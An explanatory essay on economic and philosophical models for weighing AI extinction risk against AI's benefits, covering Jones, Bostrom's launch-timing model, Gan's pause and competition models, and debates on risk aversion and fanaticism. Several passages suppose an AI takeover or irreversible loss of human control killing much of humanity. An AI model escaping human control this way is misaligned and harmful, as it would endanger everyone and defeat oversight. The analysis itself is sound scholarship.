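
Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. In the Stanford economist's simplest model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by $g = 10\%$ and carries a constant chance $\delta$ of extinction. To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life. For an average American it is about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 that person consumes in a year. If $v(c)$ is this ratio when consumption is $c$, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

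$$\delta\,v(c) < g.$$

The ratio starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. People should therefore stop the AI when $v(c)$ reaches $g/\delta$. How soon that happens depends on $\gamma$, which measures risk aversion, as $\eta$ does in Weitzman's theorem. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if $\gamma = 1$ and by three-quarters if $\gamma = 2$.

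| Extinction risk per year | γ | Years to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | None | 0% |

At a risk of 2% a year, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is below 6, so in the model people should never start using AI. The model's answer changes at a risk of about 1.7% a year. The 1% and 2% risks are hypothetical figures that Jones used to illustrate the trade-off, and he chose 10% growth as an assumption favorable to AI.

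$\gamma$ has a large effect because it can limit how much wealth improves life. With today's consumption set to 1, a year of life at consumption $c$ is worth $7 - 1/c$ when $\gamma = 2$. That is 6 today and 7 with infinite wealth, an improvement of only a sixth. At $\gamma = 1$ there is no limit, and people should accept any risk short of certain death for infinite wealth. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that economists usually assume a $\gamma$ above 1.

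Poorer people should accept more risk. At $\gamma = 2$, an American who consumes half the average has a ratio of 2.5 and should want to start the AI at any risk below 4% a year. So people who agree about every probability could still disagree about a pause because some of them are richer.

### What changes if AI also extends life

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a one-time risk. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, everyone might die at the start, but if they survive, consumption grows much faster and the death rate perhaps halves, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

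| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For $\gamma$ of 2 or 3, longer life matters far more than wealth. A simple calculation that leaves out wealth reproduces most of the effect. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. Adding a 1% death rate makes 2%, so a constant stream of good years is worth $1/0.02 = 50$ of them. Halving the death rate raises that to $1/0.015 = 67$. A gamble that turns 50 years into 67 is worth taking at any risk below 25%, however little people care about money.

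The effect of the discount rate depends on whether AI extends life. If it doesn't, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk, because extinction then counts as a larger loss. At $\gamma = 2$ with infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and he counts the extra people as a benefit. In a variant where the same number of people are born each year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%. Anyone who doesn't think a larger population is better in itself has little reason to accept the 91% figure.

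Neither model includes the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. Jones says delay may be best until the risk stops falling, and that the calculation would apply from then on.

### Paying to reduce the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the arrival of AI as given. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

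These sums leave out future generations. Jones credits the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley with the same observation. Their paper, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can already justify large spending to reduce existential risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the size Gowers had in mind, is worth $10,000 to each person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $3.4 trillion, not counting people in other countries.

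How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. Jones assumes that spending $x$ lowers the extinction risk from $\delta_0$ to

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x},$$

where $\varphi$ is the share of the risk that money can remove and $\alpha$ is how effectively it does so. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, money can remove half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The value of life comes from government practice, but the effectiveness figures are assumptions.

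In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, and optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65% of the simulations, and no spending was worthwhile in 33%.

These recommendations don't fit the paper's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000. The mismatch seems to come from the units in the March 2025 version, which measures income over the whole ten-year period but the value of life in single years of consumption. With both in the same units, baseline spending is worthwhile only if the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4%, and any spending would be worthwhile in only a minority of the simulations.

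The simpler argument for funding safety work still holds. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade costs $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.085 percentage points. Whether any program could do that is an empirical question. In Jones's baseline, this spending would lower the risk by only about 0.03 points, but cheap measures such as better security at laboratories and data centers could reduce risk more per dollar than the average safety program.

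### When to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes longer life the center of the argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AI with risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal, since everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400. Suppose the only choice is between launching it immediately, with a chance $x$ that everyone dies, and never launching it. Launching raises life expectancy if

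$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1{,}400} \approx 97\%.$$

The 97% threshold depends on people living for 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%. The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a 3% annual discount rate, the threshold falls to 44% even if people live for 1,400 years.

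In practice people can wait. Let the risk start at $p_0$ and fall at a rate $r$ as safety research advances, so that launching after $t$ years carries a risk of $p_0e^{-rt}$. With death rates of $m_0 = 1/40$ before the launch and $m_1 = 1/1{,}400$ after a successful one, life expectancy is

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, multiplied by 1,400 years. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

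$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

If the risk is 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, waiting another year lowers it by about 2.5 percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, but a launch would have had a 50% chance of killing them anyway, so the expected loss is about 1.25% and waiting is worthwhile. As the risk falls, each year of research lowers it by less, and more of the people who die in that year would have survived a launch. Once the risk falls to 32%, the loss from waiting another year exceeds the gain.

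| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Both slow and fast safety progress favor an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people die while waiting for a very small improvement. If it falls by 90% a year, researchers finish most of the work within two years. The best launch date is latest when progress is between these extremes. The result for slow progress may be hard to accept, because it means gambling on a 50% chance of extinction when researchers are making almost no progress.

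Discounting favors a longer wait in this model because most of the reward lies centuries away. A rate of 3% a year lengthens the wait from 8.8 years to 15. But if life after the launch is also twice as good, waiting delays that improvement, and the wait shrinks to 5.7 years. If life is ten times as good, the wait is about five months. Further improvements change little, since people then care almost entirely about reaching the new era alive. Bostrom also tries a version in which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, which lengthens the waits somewhat.

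The constant death rate of 1 in 40 makes the waits too short. It means that 2.5% of people, or about 205 million, die every year, but the actual figure is 0.76%, or 62 million. In the 5% row, at the actual rate, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to 12%, which takes 28 years. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait is between 8.8 and 28 years.

A more detailed version of the model divides the wait into the time before anyone can build superintelligence and a deliberate pause just before launching it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work. Under that assumption, the best pause is often a few months or years, and it can be worth hurrying to reach the point where the pause begins. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow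 to berth". When the risk is uncertain and tests give some information about it, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts only people alive today, so the loss from extinction in his model is just their remaining years of life. Many readers objected to this online. One pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected fraction of people killed. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader argued that almost anyone would find that deal monstrous, and that the 97% chance of extinction is even worse because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

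Bostrom replied that the first model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the gains are shared and whether extra years are worth less to people who already have many. Killing a random group of people may also be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected years of life are equal. This answers the objection to the 97%, but the later models can also support accepting high risks, such as the 32% in the table.

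Other readers said that people alive today care about their children and about humanity's survival, so a model of their interests should include both. Bostrom agreed that they have such preferences, and wouldn't endorse the narrow view as a complete ethics, only as one component of a more plausible view. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people in the distant future.

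The model's advice to hurry depends on people caring almost nothing about what happens after everyone now alive has died. One reader modified the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With that change, for a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the recommended wait before launch grows from 9 years to 22, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 16%.

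Critics also objected that medicine might defeat aging without superintelligence. Bostrom shows that this would justify waiting longer but doesn't estimate how likely it is, so the main results assume it won't happen. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

The model's rule is to launch when the risk falls to a fixed level, so a government that recalculated every year would find the remaining wait getting shorter as long as safety research kept reducing the risk. A reader suggested that the wait would always stay the same length, because the living always have about 40 years ahead of them, but this seems mistaken.

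### What a year of delay could buy

Bostrom's models take the rate of safety progress as given. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes it depend on how much computing power researchers get. The economist asks whether a regulator can promise both a monthly limit on the danger and a limit on the delay without knowing how productive safety research is. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard rate is

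$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

$F$ is how capable AI is, and $\dot F$ is how fast it is improving. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of operating AI at that level. This danger lasts as long as people use the AI. The term $k(F)$ is the danger of each step to a stronger system. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding $\ln 2$ to it halves both dangers. If the hazard rates over the whole period add up to $H$, the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$.

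| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly all mental work | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe in that time | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| The same chance if outside assessors limit the risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Longest acceptable delay | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up |
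| Computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Its use at full speed | 50% capabilities, 5% safety, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of a month of ordinary safety research | Removes 8.3% of all later danger | Gan's fit to the 40% figure |

None of these figures is a measurement. Gan gets the 8.3% by treating the 40% as the result of a year-long pause with ordinary safety research.

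Gan's main policy spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then computing power has quadrupled, so the developer can repeat the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as Gan estimates from the fit. If it is less productive than that, the policy can't keep the danger under the monthly limit. Customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted level, it can use a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research. This plan loses 4.1% of the five-year value but leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe.

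Gan doesn't convert lost services into lives, so the model doesn't show whether the trade is worthwhile. If losing control of AI kills half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses, lowering the risk of losing control from 75% to 8% saves about 2.7 billion expected lives. For someone who puts the risk at full speed at 5%, the same policy would lower it to about 0.3% and save about 190 million expected lives, with the same loss of services.

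The benefit of slowing AI comes almost entirely from safety research. If that research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse, because people spend longer with dangerous systems. In that case, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario.

Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, lessons from weak AI still protect people from strong AI, so it is best to pause at the start and learn first. A year's pause then cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete and research on stronger AI is three times as productive, the best pause starts after nine months and cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, but an early pause still cuts it by 45. Starting too early therefore seems a smaller mistake than waiting until the systems are already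 dangerous.

In the model, the computing power that builds up during a pause can also lower risk, because a developer with more of it can pass through the dangerous stages faster. For this reason, an early one-year pause in which nobody learns anything lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points. This result assumes that the danger of each step doesn't depend on how fast developers take it. If rushing makes mistakes more likely, the build-up could be as dangerous as Davidson's comparison to dry tinder implies.

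### Why competing developers go faster

A developer without competitors might slow down to protect itself, but several developers compete for customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three, but arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

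Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a company accepts it. With $N$ companies, a monthly discount rate $r$, a prize that makes up a share $\pi$ of the industry's value, and a measure $\kappa$ of how much an early arrival helps to win it, the hurdle is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

With $r = 0.25\%$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.075$, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. A rule that binds all three companies lowers it to $r$, or 0.25%, because no company loses ground to a rival and the companies together bear all of the danger.

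| Arrangement | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three competing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Two competing companies | 28 months | 53% |

The first row is an input, because Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's 18 months and 75% and chooses $\kappa$ so that the companies race at that speed. The informative result is the large change when the competition ends. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Safety requirements don't stop the race either. If every company has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they respond by developing faster, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects little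 slowing from the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

A 12-month delay leaves a 47% risk in this model but only 2% in Gan's other paper, although both assume the same dangers and research productivity. Companies in this model spend 5% of their computing power on safety throughout, whereas those in the other paper work only on safety for the first year. Most of the benefit of a year's delay therefore comes from how developers use the year.

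The common rule maximizes the companies' own expected value and ignores their customers and the people who would die waiting for better medicine. A 51-month delay could prevent up to 264 million lives from being saved, which equals the expected deaths from a 3.2-percentage-point risk of extinction. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, so it would still be worthwhile if a catastrophe killed more than about 5% of people on average.

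### Putting the smaller disasters back

The models differ in whose losses they count and whether the danger falls over time, but nearly all allow only one catastrophe or none.

| Model | Whose losses count | Does AI extend life? | What reduces the danger? | Possible disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, growth and risk | Everyone, including future people | In some versions | Nothing except stopping | Extinction |
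| Jones, spending | People alive today | Not explicitly | Money | Extinction |
| Bostrom, timing | People alive today | Yes, to 1,400 years | Time | Extinction |
| Gan, ceilings and deadlines | Customers, with risk reported separately | No | Safety research | Loss of control |
| Gan, competition | The companies | No | Time and safety research | Loss of control |

Counting smaller disasters as well as extinction would lower the extinction risk that Jones finds acceptable in return for growth. At $\gamma = 2$, permanently halving everyone's consumption lowers the value of a year of life from 6 to 5, so it is a sixth as bad as death. If AI were six times as likely to cause such a collapse as to cause extinction, counting the collapse would double the expected harm and roughly halve the acceptable extinction risk.

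Counting catastrophes that leave survivors would strengthen the case for spending on safety, especially for people who think extinction is unlikely. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $38,000 per person. They also gave a 1.75% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors. If such a catastrophe kills 2 billion people on average, including it raises the value to $81,000 per person. With the forecasts of the tournament's AI experts, including it raises the value from $300,000 to $520,000.

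Bostrom's advice could shift toward an earlier or a later launch. If an AI takeover killed half of humanity but the survivors still got their 1,400 years, it would do only half the harm of extinction, so a launch would look better. But if the survivors kept only their present 40 years, each would lose 97% of what a good launch would have given them, and the takeover would be nearly as bad as extinction in this model. The kind of lives the survivors would have therefore matters more than their number. Disasters caused by weaker AI during the wait would be a reason to launch sooner, unless the weaker systems stayed in use afterward.

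In Gan's models, small accidents would give the regulator some evidence of how much safety research helps. Companies would also have less reason for caution if disasters were smaller. They all have a stake in preventing a catastrophe that would destroy every company, but an accident that kills a million people might leave the industry intact while the public bears most of the loss. A rule designed to maximize the companies' profits would then let AI development move faster than is good for everyone else.

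These corrections all treat a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity as one-tenth as bad as extinction. Jones makes the same assumption, because a certain loss of 10% of people and a 10% chance of losing everyone both give each person a 10% chance of dying. Many people think the 10% chance of extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks in Jones's and Bostrom's models are too high.

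## Should a small chance of extinction count for more than its share of expected harm?

Measured in deaths, a 1% chance of extinction has the same expected harm as the certain death of 82 million people. You could object that extinction is worse than 8.2 billion deaths, so counting deaths understates its severity. Or you could accept that count and argue that a rare disaster should weigh more in a decision than its size multiplied by its probability. These arguments are independent, and they raise the weight of extinction by very different amounts.

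### Is extinction worse than its death toll?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and the second would kill only 82 million more. Parfit still thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild.

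Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, compares extinction with a war that kills 99% of people. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, the future contains 10 billion billion years of human life. The war would remove just under 8,000 billion of those years if the population recovers within a thousand years. Extinction would remove all of them, over a million times as many. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worse than the certainty of such a war.

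In the invented example, which has a 0.3% chance of extinction, using these figures would raise extinction's share of expected harm from 63% to over 99.999%. Disasters that kill two billion people would then matter almost entirely because civilization might never recover. If one in a hundred such disasters eventually led to extinction, they would account for about 2% of total expected harm.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad mentions several reasons to think extinction especially bad that don't depend on the number of future lives. Every culture and family would end, people's projects would stay unfinished, and there would be no more art, science or philosophy. These losses could make extinction worse than its death toll alone would suggest, without making it a million times worse. Other philosophers hold that there is no moral reason to create happy people, in which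 case the lives that never begin are not a loss.

In a 2003 argument known as astronomical waste, Bostrom used the size of the future to argue for putting safety ahead of speed in developing technology. If people could settle the surrounding group of galaxies, each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If a good future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it. Cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least 10 million years.

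This conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom also considered the view that only people who will exist whatever we do matter. If none of them will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a harm he put in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, speed matters as well as safety. Bostrom's 2026 model starts from that possibility.

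### How long would humanity last anyway?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but doubts that the expected future is so long. Suppose a century of human life has value $v$ and every century carries the same extinction risk $r$. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk of extinction is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Lowering this century's risk by $\Delta$, without changing later risks, is worth $\Delta v/r$, where $v$ is the value of one century and $r$ is the risk per century. If $r$ is 20%, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years of human existence, far less than 10 million years.

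People who think humanity faces great danger in every century should value each percentage point of risk reduction less, because on their view something else will probably kill everyone soon. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

The value of reducing this century's risk becomes enormous again if risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, an assumption Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterward. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

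Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom or wealth would reduce risk that much. Uniting all countries, for instance, would make governments care about more of the people at stake, but India and China each already contain over 15% of humanity, so the number of people their governments care about would grow less than sevenfold. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. That argument matters a great deal for a pause, since many people who fear AI also think that safe AI would protect humanity for a very long time. On their view, both a catastrophe and a long delay would be unusually harmful.

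Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, challenges some well-known calculations of the value of reducing existential risk. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, assuming that Earth could support $10^{16}$ future lives. But humanity faces the risk of extinction again every century, and to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, it must keep that risk below about 2 in a million in each one. A reduction that looks tiny when stated for the whole billion years may therefore require an enormous change in each century.

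Removing one extinction risk is also worth less if others remain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest cost estimate for a biosecurity program was 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates this with a total extinction risk of 20% a century and gets $50. If the program lowers the risk only in this century, the figure rises to $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

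The future population may also be much smaller than Earth could support. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates stay below replacement and at most about 30 billion more people are ever born. In that case, extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people alive now and prevent at most about 30 billion births. The total of about 38 billion lives is less than five times the number of people killed.

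*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. This is a strong objection. Thorstad's arithmetic is right for a known, constant risk, but nobody knows the risk. Suppose you are 99% sure that the risk of extinction will stay at 20% a century, but give a 1% chance to a future that lasts a billion years if people survive this century. The expected loss from extinction is then about 20,000 times as large as if you were certain of the 20%, because the average depends mostly on the most hopeful case.

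### Which changes in probability matter

The reduction in extinction risk that a pause needs to break even depends on whose lives count and how long humanity would otherwise last. The earlier estimates of the loss from a one-year delay range from 55 million to 620 million years of life.

| Whose lives count | Life-years lost in extinction | Cut in extinction risk that repays a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
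| People alive today, with 40 years left each | 330 billion | 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 530 |
| All future people, 20% risk a century | 5 trillion | 1 in 91,000 to 1 in 8,100 |
| All future people, 0.1% risk a century | 1,000 trillion | 1 in 18 million to 1 in 1.6 million |
| All future people, for a billion years | 10 million trillion | 1 in 180 billion to 1 in 16 billion |

The last three rows assume a population of 10 billion and count only the benefits that people in the near future would lose because of the delay.

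Suppose a five-year pause would lower extinction risk by 1 in 100,000, or 0.001 percentage points. Someone who counts only people alive today should reject it, and so should someone who also counts future people but expects a 20% extinction risk in every century. If the risk is instead 0.1% a century, counting future people makes the pause worthwhile, and by an enormous margin if humanity would otherwise last a billion years. These people could disagree about the pause even if they agreed about everything AI will do this century.

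### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

You can also give extinction extra weight without counting future people. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a rational person may give the worst possible outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify.

Pettigrew explains risk aversion with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who values every new species equally. One nature reserve is certain to have 49 new species. Another has a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of none. The second reserve has a higher average, 50, but it seems reasonable to prefer the certain 49.

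Buchak's theory allows this by changing the probability of getting *at least* a given amount. If $u_1 < u_2 < \dots < u_k$ are the possible values, and $P_i$ is the probability of getting at least $u_i$, then

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} R(P_i)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}).$$

The function $R$ describes a person's attitude to risk. If $R(p)=p$, the result is the ordinary average. If $R(p)=p^2$, Sheila's 50% chance of 100 species counts as 25%, so the risky reserve is worth 25 species and she should choose the 49 species instead. In effect, the theory applies $R$ to each probability on an exceedance curve before measuring the area under it.

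Now suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody. The chance that 8.2 billion people survive is 99%, which $R(p)=p^2$ turns into 98.01%. The danger therefore counts as much as the certain loss of 163 million lives, not 82 million. More generally, with $R(p)=p^n$, a probability $q$ of the worst outcome gets the weight

$$1-(1-q)^n,$$

which is about $nq$ when $q$ is small. A person with $n=2$ should accept roughly twice the usual cost to remove a small chance of extinction. That could change the verdict on a pause near the break-even point, but the effect is modest compared with counting future people, which multiplies the loss from extinction by about 15 in the second row of the table and by 30 million in the last.

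### When risk aversion favors extinction

A small chance of extinction gets extra weight only if extinction is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew considers four futures: a long happy one, a middling one, extinction within a century, and a long miserable one that is as bad as the happy one is good. He gives the happy future a probability of one in a million and the miserable future one in a billion.

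Suppose a donation to keep humanity alive and flourishing raises the chance of the happy future by 3 in 10 billion. It also raises the chance of the miserable one by 1 in 10 billion, because people have to survive for either to happen. If the happy future is worth $10^{19}$ units and the miserable one is equally bad, the donation adds 3 billion expected units and subtracts 1 billion, so ordinary expected value favors it.

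With $R(p)=p^{1.5}$, the gain counts as only about 4.5 million units and the loss as 1.5 billion, because this function gives very little weight to a small chance of the best outcome. A risk-averse donor who counts all future people should therefore refuse, and would do better to support a peaceful end to humanity. The required risk aversion is mild. Someone with this attitude would trade Sheila's gamble for a guarantee of about 35 species.

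Pettigrew goes further and argues that even people who like risk should choose this way for others. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader can't consult the rest before a dangerous section. Five would go on and three would turn back, and he thinks the leader should turn back. If so, a moral choice should give extra weight to the more cautious people it affects. Pettigrew finds the conclusion about extinction troubling and looks for ways to resist it.

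Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer several reasons why risk aversion may not justify causing extinction. Whatever their own attitude to risk, the leader may have a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. People's choices today also affect who will exist and how cautious those future people will be, so it is unclear whose attitude should count. Even a very risk-averse person could reduce the chance of a miserable future by opposing dictatorship, war and factory farming, which would also help people now. Trying to cause extinction would probably involve violence and could make a miserable future more likely.

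These replies are persuasive about what to do, but they don't refute Pettigrew's point about the ranking of outcomes. Buchak has used the same theory to argue that preventing extinction should take priority over improving people's health today, which should in turn take priority over raising the chances of a wonderful distant future. A risk-averse person who thinks nothing is worse than extinction has an extra reason to support an AI pause that makes extinction less likely. Someone who fears permanent tyranny more would also ask whether enforcing the pause could create the surveillance state that Barnett warned about.

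### Ruin and the worst case

Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) defend a stricter rule for ruin, meaning harm that is irreversible and could spread through the whole system. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms, such as a nuclear accident. If an action might ruin everyone, they would forbid it unless its supporters can show with near certainty that it is safe. This is a version of the precautionary principle, which calls for protection before anyone has proved that a danger is real.

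Their main reason is that small risks of ruin add up. If people take a gamble 100 times, with a 1% chance of ruin each time, the chance that they are ruined at least once is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. This is the same as the risk-weighting formula above, so a person with $n=100$ treats a single gamble as if humanity had to take it 100 times.

The argument works well against repeatedly taking such gambles. It is weaker against a single gamble, since a 1% risk taken once stays at 1%. It also assumes that people can refuse the other gambles. If they can't, the same arithmetic supports Thorstad, because avoiding one danger achieves less if many others will follow.

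The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) discusses maximin, a form of the earlier worst-case rule that ignores probabilities. He thinks it is usually a terrible rule for regulation, because it can impose huge costs to prevent something very unlikely. But he thinks it can make sense when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. People who regard all estimates of the probability of extinction by AI as guesses might conclude that AI is such a case.

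But continuing AI development could lead to extinction by AI, and stopping it could lead to extinction by an engineered pandemic that better AI would have prevented. Maximin then treats the two options as equally bad, even if the chance of extinction is 10% with development and 0.01% without it. To prefer one, you have to compare the probabilities, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Taleb's rule has a similar problem when both acting and refraining could end in ruin, because neither side can show that its choice is almost certainly safe.

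Maximin is therefore most useful where the alternative has no comparable danger. That is probably true of postponing one training run for a month while researchers check it, but probably not of a worldwide ban lasting decades.

### Pascal's mugging

If extinction would destroy an enormous future, even a tiny change in its probability can outweigh almost anything else. Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal, which Russell (2022) retells and continues in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger in a dark alley claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet. Even if Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 10 quadrillion that the stranger is telling the truth, the expected gain is 100 happy days. If Pascal chose a lower probability, the stranger could promise more days.

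Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential to make the same kind of offer. Someone who doesn't believe in magic is still vulnerable if they accept that the future could be vast and that a stranger's project might have some tiny chance of saving it.

Philosophers call the underlying principle fanaticism. It holds that a gamble with any probability of winning above zero is better than any guaranteed benefit, if the prize is large enough. Weitzman's dismal theorem raises a similar difficulty for losses, because the harm can grow faster than its probability shrinks.

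Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts fanaticism despite a very unattractive example. With $2,000, you could save one person from malaria for certain, or fund research that has a minuscule chance of eventually allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Fanaticism implies that funding the research is better, however small the chance. Wilkinson agrees that this is counterintuitive but doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

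Wilkinson's main argument is that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. For example, the better choice today could depend on how people's lives went in ancient Egypt, which you can't affect. If the total value of lives has an upper limit, good lives in the past bring the world closer to it and leave less value for you to add.

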